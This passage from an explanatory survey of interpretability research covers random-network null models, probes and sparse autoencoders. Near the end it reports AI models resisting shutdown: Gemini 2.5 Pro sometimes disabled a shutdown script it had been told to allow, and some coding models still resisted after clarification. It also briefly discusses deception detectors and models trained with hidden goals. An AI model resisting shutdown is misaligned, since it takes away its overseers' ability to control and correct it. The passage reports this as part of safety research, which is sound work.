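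In the control tasks mentioned earlier, John Hewitt and Percy Liang kept the trained network and randomised the labels instead. Each word gets an arbitrary label, so "nest" might always be a 7 and "egg" always a 3. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word, so its score measures how much it can memorise.

### Film reviews and a random BERT

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on a BERT with random weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they tested whether the directions in which the activations varied most correlated with the review being positive or negative. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level before any correction. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment better than chance.

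The researchers don't expect the individual correlations to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, and they call this the easy case. In harder cases, an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network.

The signal from the salmon's brain was noise, so a second scan would have picked out different places. A random BERT is different because it computes a fixed function of the words it receives. "Wonderful" and "awful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. Collecting more reviews would make that result more secure.

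*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an explanation can go wrong.

- **Estimation error:** the result would change with another random seed or dataset, or it comes from running many tests without a correction, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification:** even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Anyone who considered only clocks would have this problem with a network that uses the pizza method.
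- **Non-identifiability:** several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the XOR networks.
- **A measure that does not match the claim:** for example, a researcher reports that a probe can read a property as evidence that the network computes it.

The film-review demonstration combines the first and last of these problems. Ordinary statistical practice deals with estimation error, and null models reveal many cases where the measure doesn't match the claim. Neither resolves non-identifiability, which the paper describes as the deeper problem.

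### Counting random networks

The proposed test compares the trained network's score with the scores of $B$ null models analysed in the same way:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of null runs scoring at least as high}}{B + 1}.$$

Suppose a probe reads some property off a trained network with 82% accuracy. A researcher makes 99 random networks, trains a probe on each, and finds that three of the probes reach 82% or more. Then

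$$p = \frac{1 + 3}{99 + 1} = 0.04.$$

The formula adds one to the numerator and denominator to count the trained network as a member of the group. If the trained network were no different from the 99 random networks, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come in the top four 4% of the time. The number of random networks also limits how strong the evidence can get, since $p$ cannot fall below 0.01 with 99 of them or about 0.048 with 20.

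A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well as the trained network, but the trained network may be only slightly better. If the 99 probes on random networks averaged 80%, training would have added only two points. Testing all 12 layers of BERT and reporting the best one repeats the salmon mistake of not correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the 5% threshold by 12, and a $p$ that small requires at least 239 random networks.

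The researchers applied the test to three probing tasks, with 100 random networks for each. In the first, probes on every layer of the trained BERT predicted the sentiment of 1,000 film-review sentences much better than guessing, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks. BERT may still represent sentiment, because the words in a review, even without their order, are often enough to tell whether the reviewer liked the film, and random layers preserve much of that information. Reviews whose sentiment depends on how the words combine would be a better test.

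The second task was to identify parts of speech, which probes on BERT do very accurately. Only probes on the middle layers still did significantly better than probes on the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing.

The third task repeated a well-known experiment that looks for a world map inside a language model. The researchers trained probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, a small public language model. This time they kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token before the first layer) and randomised only the layers above them. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, whereas the trained layers increased it slightly. The final trained layers were clearly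 better than the random ones, but much of the information about location was already in the embeddings. Researchers who compared the probes only with guessing would have credited that information to the layers.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) produces thousands of features, too many to label by hand, so researchers often have a language model read text on which a feature is active and write a description of the feature. They score the description by how well a language model can use it to tell where the feature is active in other text. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) asked whether these scores depend on the network having learned anything.

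They trained SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the layer had activations, with 32 active at a time. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and compared five versions of the models:

- the ordinary trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size;
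- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
- the model as it was before training began;
- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token received a new random vector.

The score was the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the largest model, the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near chance. On other common measures, such as how accurately the SAE rebuilt the activations, the trained and randomised versions were also closer to each other than either was to the control. The trained and randomised scores differed more clearly in the smallest model, and earlier work on one-layer transformers had also found a clear difference.

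The control helps explain the result. A random transformer still gives the token "nest" much the same starting vector each time, so an SAE can find a feature that is active on "nest", and "the word nest" describes that feature very well. In the control, "nest" has no consistent vector, and the descriptions fail. Joshi and colleagues classify these scores as evidence of association because they show that a description predicts when a feature is active, but not whether the feature has any role in the model's behaviour.

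Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the features. If $q_t$ is the share of a feature's activation that falls on token $t$, then the entropy

$$H = -\sum_t q_t \log_2 q_t$$

is 0 for a feature that responds to a single token and 3 for one that responds equally to eight. Entropy rose through the layers of the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract. It was generally lower in the randomised models and did not rise in this way. Entropy is a crude measure of abstraction, since the meaningless features of the control had high entropy throughout, but it detected something that the description scores missed.

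The paper was originally titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. The new title is a better summary, because the experiment shows a weakness in the scores and doesn't show that SAEs find nothing more in trained models.

### Random directions in a trained model

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) asked the same question of the SAE rather than the network. They kept the trained model, mainly Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and prevented parts of the SAE from learning. In one version, the directions that the SAE uses to rebuild activations stayed at random values. In another, the weights that determine when each feature is active stayed random. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity to their starting points at 0.8 or above.

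The table shows how much of the variation in activations each SAE reconstructed, and how well researchers could use its features to change one fact the model gives about something without changing others (for example, to make it place Paris in Japan but still say that Parisians speak French). The two columns come from different SAE designs.

| SAE | Variation rebuilt | Editing score |
|---|---|---|
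| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72–0.74 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | Up to 0.78 |
| Random directions | 0.58 | 0.57–0.62 |
| Random activation patterns | 0.60 | 0.63 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. That holds for the soft-frozen version, which also came close on description scores (0.88 against 0.90), but it overstates how well the others did. With random activation patterns, only about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7.

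The soft-frozen SAE's directions are also less random than the name suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction at right angles to that starting point. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the best match to a given direction among this SAE's 73,728 random ones would be only around 0.1. The soft-frozen SAE could therefore move its directions much closer to useful ones during training, so its success doesn't show that random directions are good enough.

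The stronger evidence comes from the probing test, in which researchers try to predict a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single feature. At one setting, the SAE with completely random directions scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained one. An SAE has so many features that some will be related to the concept by chance. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that the SAE learned useful directions.

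An SAE early in its own training is another possible baseline. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, saved 28 copies of each along the way, and scored every copy on a standard set of benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks remove the features most closely tied to a concept and check the effect on probes. With 500 features removed, scores on both fell as training went on. With ten removed, a standard setting, scores on one of them also fell for two of the four SAEs. By these scores, training made the SAEs worse, although they steadily improved at reconstructing the activations.

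### Aligning an algorithm with a random network

Interventions are meant to give stronger evidence than descriptions or probes, but some of them also succeed on random networks. Distributed alignment search, which Makelov's group used on GPT-2, looks for a direction that carries one of an algorithm's variables. More generally, researchers fit an alignment map $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. They replace some of the coordinates with those from another input, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and let the network continue. The interchange intervention accuracy is how often the network then gives the answer that the algorithm would give after the same swap.

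Researchers normally restrict $\phi$ to linear maps, which amount to rotating the coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, one can align any network with any algorithm for its task, so a perfect score would mean nothing. The proof assumes that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can;
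- different inputs always produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output;
- the network has enough room to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order;
- the network gives the right answers when left alone.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input leaves distinct activations, a sufficiently powerful map can identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and put it in a separate coordinate. After the swap, the inverse map can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the required answer, so the map itself has carried out the algorithm.

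The theorem shows only that such a map exists, and training might not find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps for small networks and for Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The small networks' task was to classify two pairs of inputs as alike if both pairs contained equal inputs or both contained unequal ones. With a powerful non-linear map, even an untrained network reached over 80% interchange accuracy on this yes-or-no task.

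The researchers tested the Pythia models on the indirect-object task used in earlier work on GPT-2. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". On examples not used to fit it, an eight-layer non-linear map achieved 100% accuracy for untrained models of every size. The two smallest models never learned the task, even with full training. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that can do the task.

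Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy only on the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their accuracy rose as that model learned the task. Simpler non-linear maps, with one or two layers, reached perfect accuracy, but only after the model had been trained.

Sutter and colleagues argue that a linear map could miss some features, which may be encoded non-linearly, but that there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Comparing trained models with random ones partly solves this problem. If a map of a given complexity scores 100% on both, its success on the trained model is no evidence that the model implements the algorithm. If it succeeds only on the trained model, that difference needs an explanation. The comparison can't provide evidence for a variable encoded so intricately that any map able to find it would also succeed on a random network.

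### Choosing a null model

Different null models remove different things, so a result can survive one comparison and fail another.

| Null model | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Does the result depend on training at all? |
| Random layers, trained embeddings | Do the trained layers add anything to the embeddings? |
| One block of the network random | Does the result depend on what that block learned? |
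| Activations rotated at random | Is there anything special about individual neurons? |
| An earlier copy from training | Had the structure appeared by then? |
| Shuffled labels | Could the method reach this score by fitting noise? |
| SAE with random directions | Did the SAE need to learn its directions? |

The wrong null model can make the comparison useless. For example, rotating the activations doesn't change what a linear probe can read from them, so a probe could never outperform that null model. Rotation is useful for testing a claim about single neurons, because it mixes the neurons together.

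Random weights can be chosen in different ways. In Heap's experiment, models with random weights of the same magnitude as the trained ones resembled the trained models more closely than models with Pythia's real starting weights did. A researcher who used only the starting weights might have thought that learning caused a difference that came from the magnitude of the weights.

A fully random network is also a poor comparison for many causal claims, because it lacks the behaviour the claim is about. A random version of Claude 3.5 Haiku would not output "Austin", so a failure to make it output "Sacramento" would be little evidence about the Texas features. Applying random pushes to the trained model, as suggested earlier, gives a better comparison.

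### Real structure in random networks

One objection to testing methods on random networks is that finding something in one is not necessarily an error. Unlike a dead salmon shown photographs, a random network does process its input. Heap and colleagues accept that an SAE might correctly describe the simple computation a random transformer performs.

They illustrate this with activations built from a few active features, $\mathbf{x} = D\mathbf{z}$, where most entries of $\mathbf{z}$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

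$$W\mathbf{x} = (WD)\mathbf{z}.$$

A random layer changes the directions that represent features, but the same few features remain active. If language already has this sparse structure, a random layer can pass it on, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find it. Experiments with small networks suggest that random layers may also make activations look sparser than the input. The experiments don't show which effect matters more in transformers.

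This objection is right, and it changes what a positive result on a random network means. A probe that finds parts of speech in a random BERT has found real information, but it would be a mistake to say that BERT learned to compute that information in training. Evidence for that claim has to come from how much better the probe does on the trained network than on the random one. The random network's result doesn't count against the weaker claim that the information is present.

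The opposite objection is that the test is too easy to pass, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting such artifacts "a low bar". Training changes a network in many ways, so many structures will differ from those in a random network without explaining the behaviour in question. A probe found far more grammar in BERT's attention heads than in those of a nearly random BERT, so the heads passed a version of this test, but that didn't show that BERT used them. Incompatible explanations can also pass together, because the test compares each one only with random networks.

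Even this low standard can take a lot of computation to meet. The paper points out that some null models need only one extra run of the network, and retraining probes takes little computation, but each SAE in the Gemma experiments took about 12 hours to train on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training SAEs on the 20 random networks needed for $p$ to fall below 0.05 would take about ten days for a single layer.

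## Sparse autoencoder features and their usefulness

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find well-labelled features even in a transformer with random weights, so a good label is weak evidence that a trained model uses the concept it names. Many researchers had hoped that SAE features would be the concepts a model computes with, and that a large enough SAE would list them all. Others later tested this by checking whether different SAEs produce the same features and whether those features help with practical tasks. The results were disappointing enough that one of the main groups working on SAEs now judges interpretability research by its usefulness, though critics dispute whether that is the right test.

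### How an SAE learns its features

An SAE works on the activations $\mathbf{x}$ at one point in a model. Its encoder turns them into a list $\mathbf{f}$ of feature activities, most of which are zero, and its decoder uses the list to rebuild the activations:

$$\mathbf{f} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}.$$

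The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the rebuilt activations are a weighted sum of feature directions plus a constant. Training adjusts the weights $W$ and the constants $\mathbf{b}$ to minimise

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda S(\mathbf{f}).$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises the SAE for using many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. In early SAEs, $S$ was the sum of the features' activities, known as the L1 penalty. This penalty makes active features weaker than they should be, which harms the reconstruction. Some newer designs, called TopK SAEs, drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features.

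A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not refer to concepts. The hope that its features will match concepts depends on the assumption that the network being studied represents each input by combining a few concepts from a large stock. Even if that is true, the training data may not be enough to tell the concepts apart. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that if two features always occur together, no objective of this kind can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

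Training for sparsity can also favour the wrong features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six features would be enough, with two active for a blue square. But an SAE with room for nine could give each combination its own feature, so that only one would be active.

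Suppose the directions for "blue" and "square" have length one and are at right angles, and the activations for a blue square are their sum. If the autoencoder uses separate features for blue and square, each has an activity of 1 and the L1 penalty is 2. If it uses a single "blue square" feature, the activity and the penalty are both $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both versions reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the penalty pushes training towards the combined feature, even though the network represents colour and shape separately.

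### What 95% of the loss leaves out

Researchers usually report four indicators for an SAE.

| Indicator | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | How far the rebuilt activations are from the originals | Small errors that matter a lot to the output |
| Sparsity (L0) | How many features are active at once, on average | Features that are combinations, such as "blue square" |
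| Automatic label score | How well a description predicts where a feature is active | Whether the model uses the feature |
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the originals | Which abilities suffered |

Loss recovered comes closest to measuring the model's behaviour. It compares the damage from inserting the SAE with the damage from setting the activations to zero:

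$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}.$$

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0, zeroing a layer raises it to 10.0, and inserting the SAE gives 3.35. The SAE then recovers

$$\frac{10.0 - 3.35}{10.0 - 3.0} = \frac{6.65}{7.0} = 95\%.$$

This comparison makes the SAE seem to capture more than it does, because the baseline is a model that can barely predict text. Giving equal probability to 50,000 tokens would produce a loss of 10.8. The remaining increase in loss of 0.35 corresponds to a drop of about 30% in the typical probability of the right token. For comparison, suppressing grammar-tracking heads had raised BERT's loss by 0.25 after 100,000 steps.

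Closing a gap of 0.35 by training can also take a lot of computation. Suppose, for illustration, that loss in some family of models is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training. Since $(3.35/3.0)^{20} \approx 9$, a model with a loss of 3.35 would have been trained with about a ninth of the computation used for one with a loss of 3.0. By this measure, inserting the SAE would be equivalent to removing most of the training computation.

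An average also doesn't show which tokens the model predicts worse. If the SAE left 90% of tokens unaffected, the loss on the other 10% would rise by an average of 3.5, making the typical probability of the right token 33 times lower. The SAE would still recover 95% of the loss even if those were the tokens that need arithmetic or a rare fact.

The percentage also depends on the choice of ablation, as faithfulness scores for circuits do. If replacing the layer with its average activations gave a loss of 6.5 instead of 10.0, the same SAE would recover only 90%. The smallest SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 small, for example, recovered 91.5% of the loss with zero ablation as the baseline, but 87.6% with mean ablation. It is better to report the increase in loss itself, preferably broken down by kind of text.

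### The search for a complete list

According to Leask and colleagues, Trenton Bricken and colleagues conjectured in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) that an SAE with enough features might find a model's "true features". In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Some researchers hoped that a complete list of features would let them verify safety properties, for instance that a model will never lie.

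Even these early papers contained evidence that the list of features depends on the size of the SAE. Bricken's group found a feature for base64, a way of encoding data as text. In a larger SAE, this feature split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Templeton's group found that a larger SAE had features for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no feature divides into simpler ones. According to Lin and Liu, the early SAE papers needed similar assumptions but did not formally state them. Feature splitting does not necessarily violate these conditions, because a small SAE might be too coarse. If so, SAEs should settle on the same features as they get larger.

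### SAEs of different sizes

To test this, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 features. They then added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If a feature improves the reconstruction, it supplies information that the smaller SAE lacked. If it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE probably had this information already, and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

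The result depended mostly on whether the smaller SAE had a feature pointing in a similar direction. The researchers called a feature "novel" if its closest match in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, an earlier post by Bussmann and Leask, gives the counts for the SAEs with 1,536 and 768 features.

| Feature of the larger SAE | Improved the smaller SAE | Made it worse |
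|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing feature | 281 | 598 |

One novel feature was active on the phrase "make sure", and no feature in the smaller SAE had a cosine similarity to it above about 0.3. Adding all the novel features to the smaller SAE cut its reconstruction error by almost 10%.

The post says 35% of the larger SAE's features are novel, and Lin and Liu repeat the figure as about a third. But the counts in the table come to 657 out of 1,536, or 43%. The exact share isn't very meaningful, because the post calls the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and 281 features on the "similar" side also improved the reconstruction.

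Small SAEs leave things out, but a large enough one might still find everything. The stronger objection to this idea is that larger SAEs also seem to learn combinations of features. Leask and colleagues tested for these by training a second SAE, a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 feature directions of one of their SAEs. The meta-SAE had to rebuild each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-features.

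The meta-SAE decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein, for example, into meta-features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed the direction for Android, the phone operating system, into meta-features for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a feature's meta-features, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is an easy test because the other four options were random features. The meta-SAE also left about 45% of the variation in the directions unexplained.

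These results show that many directions are approximately sums of simpler, interpretable ones. It is less clear whether GPT-2 treats Einstein as a combination of such parts. A model could have a dedicated feature for Einstein that points partly towards "scientist" because later layers have to process him much like other scientists. To tell which is the case, one would have to change the supposed parts separately and see whether the model's predictions about Einstein change accordingly.

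The smaller SAEs miss information and the larger ones contain features that look composite, so no size is an obvious choice for producing a canonical list of features. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. When they tested single features as classifiers on eight datasets, the relationship between SAE size and accuracy varied by dataset.

### The same data with a different seed

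Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia-160m, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

The features of an SAE have no natural order, so the researchers had to pair them up. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Only 42% of features were shared, and the figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 features on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.

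Training more SAEs slowly reduced the share of features without a counterpart. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Features that appeared in more of the SAEs had better label scores on average, but many that appeared in only one were also interpretable. For instance, one SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The feature it was matched with in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

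Earlier studies had found much more agreement. Leask and colleagues report that 94% of features had a close match in another SAE of the same size. Those SAEs were mostly smaller and used the L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with the L1 penalty and after longer training, but less when SAEs had more features. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than L1 SAEs did, even when equally sparse. The figures of 30% and 42% are therefore not typical of every SAE, but the largest SAEs, which people hoped would be the most complete, tended to overlap least.

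High agreement would not show that the features are the model's concepts either. If the L1 penalty favours a feature for "blue square" over separate features for "blue" and "square", SAEs trained from every seed may learn "blue square". SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Nikita Balagansky and colleagues successfully matched features between SAEs on adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, but Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that all the Gemma 2 SAEs in the collection they used had started from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose think the matching probably depended on the shared seed.

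Disagreement between seeds weakens claims about a single feature less than it weakens lists of the concepts a model uses. If another transcoder trained on Claude 3.5 Haiku had no Texas feature, pushing the activations along the first transcoder's directions would still have produced "Sacramento". But someone who used the second transcoder to list the concepts Haiku relies on would have left out Texas, and might have included something the first one lacks. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not list the features a model truly uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly says in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

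### Do SAE features make better probes?

An SAE's division of the activations may still be useful even if it is only one of many. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested whether it is on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as predicting whether a headline appeared on a front page. They trained probes on the activations of the language model Gemma 2 9B at the last token of each text.

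An ordinary probe reads the activations directly. The SAE probe read only the 16 or 128 features whose activity differed most between the two classes in the training examples. If those features are concepts the model uses, such a probe might need fewer examples and be less likely to fit accidental patterns.

The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had good alternatives. For each task, they chose the best of five ordinary methods, including logistic regression (a weighted sum of the activations turned into a probability), based on validation data. They then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options and compared the two choices on separate test data. This avoids trying many SAEs and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test.

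| Condition | Range tested | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Enough balanced data | Up to 1,024 examples | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; slightly worse on average |
| Little data | From 2 to 1,024 examples | No average improvement |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive | No average improvement |
| Wrong labels | Up to half of labels flipped | No average improvement over logistic regression |
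| Unfamiliar inputs | Eight tasks with altered texts | Often worse than logistic regression |

The last row is the most surprising, because an interpretable feature should be less tied to the details of the training texts. In one task, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. It was not active on the French phrase. A label such as "mentions of living rooms" had left out the fact that the feature responded to English words.

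Other labels were wrong. One feature, which identified places in Italy with a score of 0.989, had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". The researchers also compared eight SAE designs published over about 14 months. Newer designs did slightly better as probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a small advantage for SAE probes, and Kantamneni and colleagues showed how a weak baseline could produce an apparent advantage. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, the SAE probe did better than the ordinary probe on 2.2% of datasets. When the SAE probe used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while the ordinary probe still used only the last token, that share rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probe could also draw on the whole text. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of 46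 datasets, so the exact figures are uncertain.

SAEs had done well in some smaller studies. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Samuel Marks and others used SAE features to find and remove bias in classifiers, and Adam Karvonen and others found them better than the alternatives at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) when labelled data was scarce. But Eoin Farrell and others found SAE features less effective than baselines for removing knowledge about biological weapons from a model.

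The negative result on probes is good evidence against using SAE features for classification, but weaker evidence against the features being real. An SAE probe receives only information that was already in the activations, and the SAE loses some of it, so the probe can outperform one trained on the raw activations only if SAE features are a better starting point for learning. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might offer little advantage when a simple probe can learn the relevant direction from a few hundred examples. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe probing as a proxy for what researchers want from SAEs.

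### Finding what nobody was looking for

The same experiments suggest that a better use for SAEs is finding flaws in datasets. One task used CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A feature that seemed to respond to ungrammatical text often didn't match the labels, and many of the sentences where they differed did look ungrammatical. When three large language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, their majority answer differed from the label 25% of the time. In another task, a feature scored 0.82 at separating human writing from ChatGPT's, but it responded mostly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space.

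Kantamneni and colleagues found afterwards that logistic regression could reveal both problems. They count this against SAEs, since a simpler method would have been enough. But they noticed the problems because of the SAE features, and it is easier to show that a method can find a problem once the problem is known. On the mislabelled CoLA sentences, the single feature also did considerably better than logistic regression. A fairer test of discovery would be to give one team SAEs and another only simpler tools, without telling either what to look for, and compare what they find.

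Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, draws the line in roughly this place. Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, says that SAEs are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but lose to linear probes and steering vectors when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. Kenny Peng and colleagues had made this the title of a 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. (Nanda is also an author of Leask's and Kantamneni's papers, so these are not fully independent opinions.)

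His team had reached this view after spending much of 2024 on SAEs. In the first half of the year it worked on improving reconstruction for a given level of sparsity, and Nanda says this taught him little about whether SAEs were useful. The team learned more when it tested SAEs on tasks. It had expected SAE probes to cope better with unfamiliar data, but mostly they did not. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget information. The one partial exception the team mentions is that SAE features seem to make good classifiers of personal information, though not on English-only data. The team decided to work less on SAEs because the benefits didn't justify the amount of effort the field was putting into them.

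### The pragmatic position

Nanda's team drew a broader lesson and gave up the aim of reverse-engineering whole networks. It now starts from a practical goal for making advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star. Since researchers usually can't test that goal on today's models, they choose a proxy task, an objective test that should track progress towards it. A proxy is good enough if success on it would change their minds about how close they are to the goal.

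They then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning, or using a probe. They use more complicated methods only if those work better. In Nanda's favourite example, Anthropic researchers changed how Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved in safety tests by subtracting a single direction from its activations.

In an example from his own team, the researchers used no internal evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was unsure which instruction took priority. When the researchers told it that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied. But another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally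 resisted after the same clarification.

Nanda says that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself" in research, and an objective proxy task can show that an attractive explanation is wrong. A proxy task can also test whether an explanation is important, since a true explanation may be useless. The team accepts that curiosity can lead to good research, but advises people to explore for a fixed time, perhaps two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms they have found something.

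One objection is that this schedule would discourage the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have named a practical task that their work would improve, let alone within two weeks. The team concedes that some researchers should do open-ended work, and says that people can extend the deadline if they do so deliberately. But it claims that too many interpretability researchers currently prefer such work, a judgement that outsiders can't easily check.

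### Proxies that drift from the goal

A more general problem is that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law). For example, SAE researchers used reconstruction error as a proxy for finding a model's concepts, and reduced it for a year or more without learning much about those concepts. A practical task may be a better proxy, but it can fail in the same way.

Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model openly writes that it is going to lie. It might score perfectly on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives people more carefully. The team says researchers should keep looking for cases where their own proxies fail, for instance by testing on different data, and replace any proxy that stops tracking the goal.

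A proxy task is useful only if someone can tell when it has stopped tracking the real goal. If the goal is to catch deception in future models, nobody can measure success directly, which is why researchers need a proxy. A partial solution is to keep some tests away from the people developing the method. If scores on the chosen task keep rising while scores on the reserved tests stay flat, the developers are probably fitting the method to quirks of the task. But the reserved tests could all share a blind spot, such as relying on models that lie clumsily.

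Another worry is that researchers will pursue practical scores instead of understanding. Methods that examine a model's internals are usually slower and more complicated than methods that don't, so if both are judged on the same task, researchers may keep only whatever raises the score. For example, someone could use a steering vector to make a model behave badly less often without learning what caused the behaviour.

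The team replies that a proxy task can test understanding directly. The task can be as simple as predicting the effect of an intervention. In a more elaborate one, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who hadn't been told the goal tried to discover it. The team sees a weakness in this test, because some solutions amounted to searching the training data for suspicious documents, but still considers it useful. The test does reward finding out something true about the model.

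This reply works, but it narrows the disagreement. The test in which repeating "Mary" made GPT-2 choose the wrong name and the California swap would both count as proxy tasks in this sense. Nobody in the dispute objects to testing predictions. They still disagree about whether a method's success on a practical task should count as evidence that it will succeed elsewhere, when nobody knows why it succeeded.

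### When success carries over

Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy justifies a wider conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. In the "living room" example, a feature for the idea of a living room and a feature for the English phrase would get the same score on English texts, but only the feature for the idea would work in French. A high score on English texts therefore doesn't show which feature a user has.

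Some researchers describe the failure of SAE probes on unfamiliar data as a failure of identification, meaning that the training data did not determine which feature would generalise. They argue that the failure should therefore have been predictable, and that it is a reason to improve how researchers constrain and evaluate SAEs rather than discard them.

That explains why a probe trained on English could fail in French, but not why SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. Both were trained on the same labelled English texts, which were equally uninformative for each. Something about the SAE's features must have made the SAE probes do worse. Perhaps the probes could use only a limited number of features, and the best ones in English happened to be specific to English.

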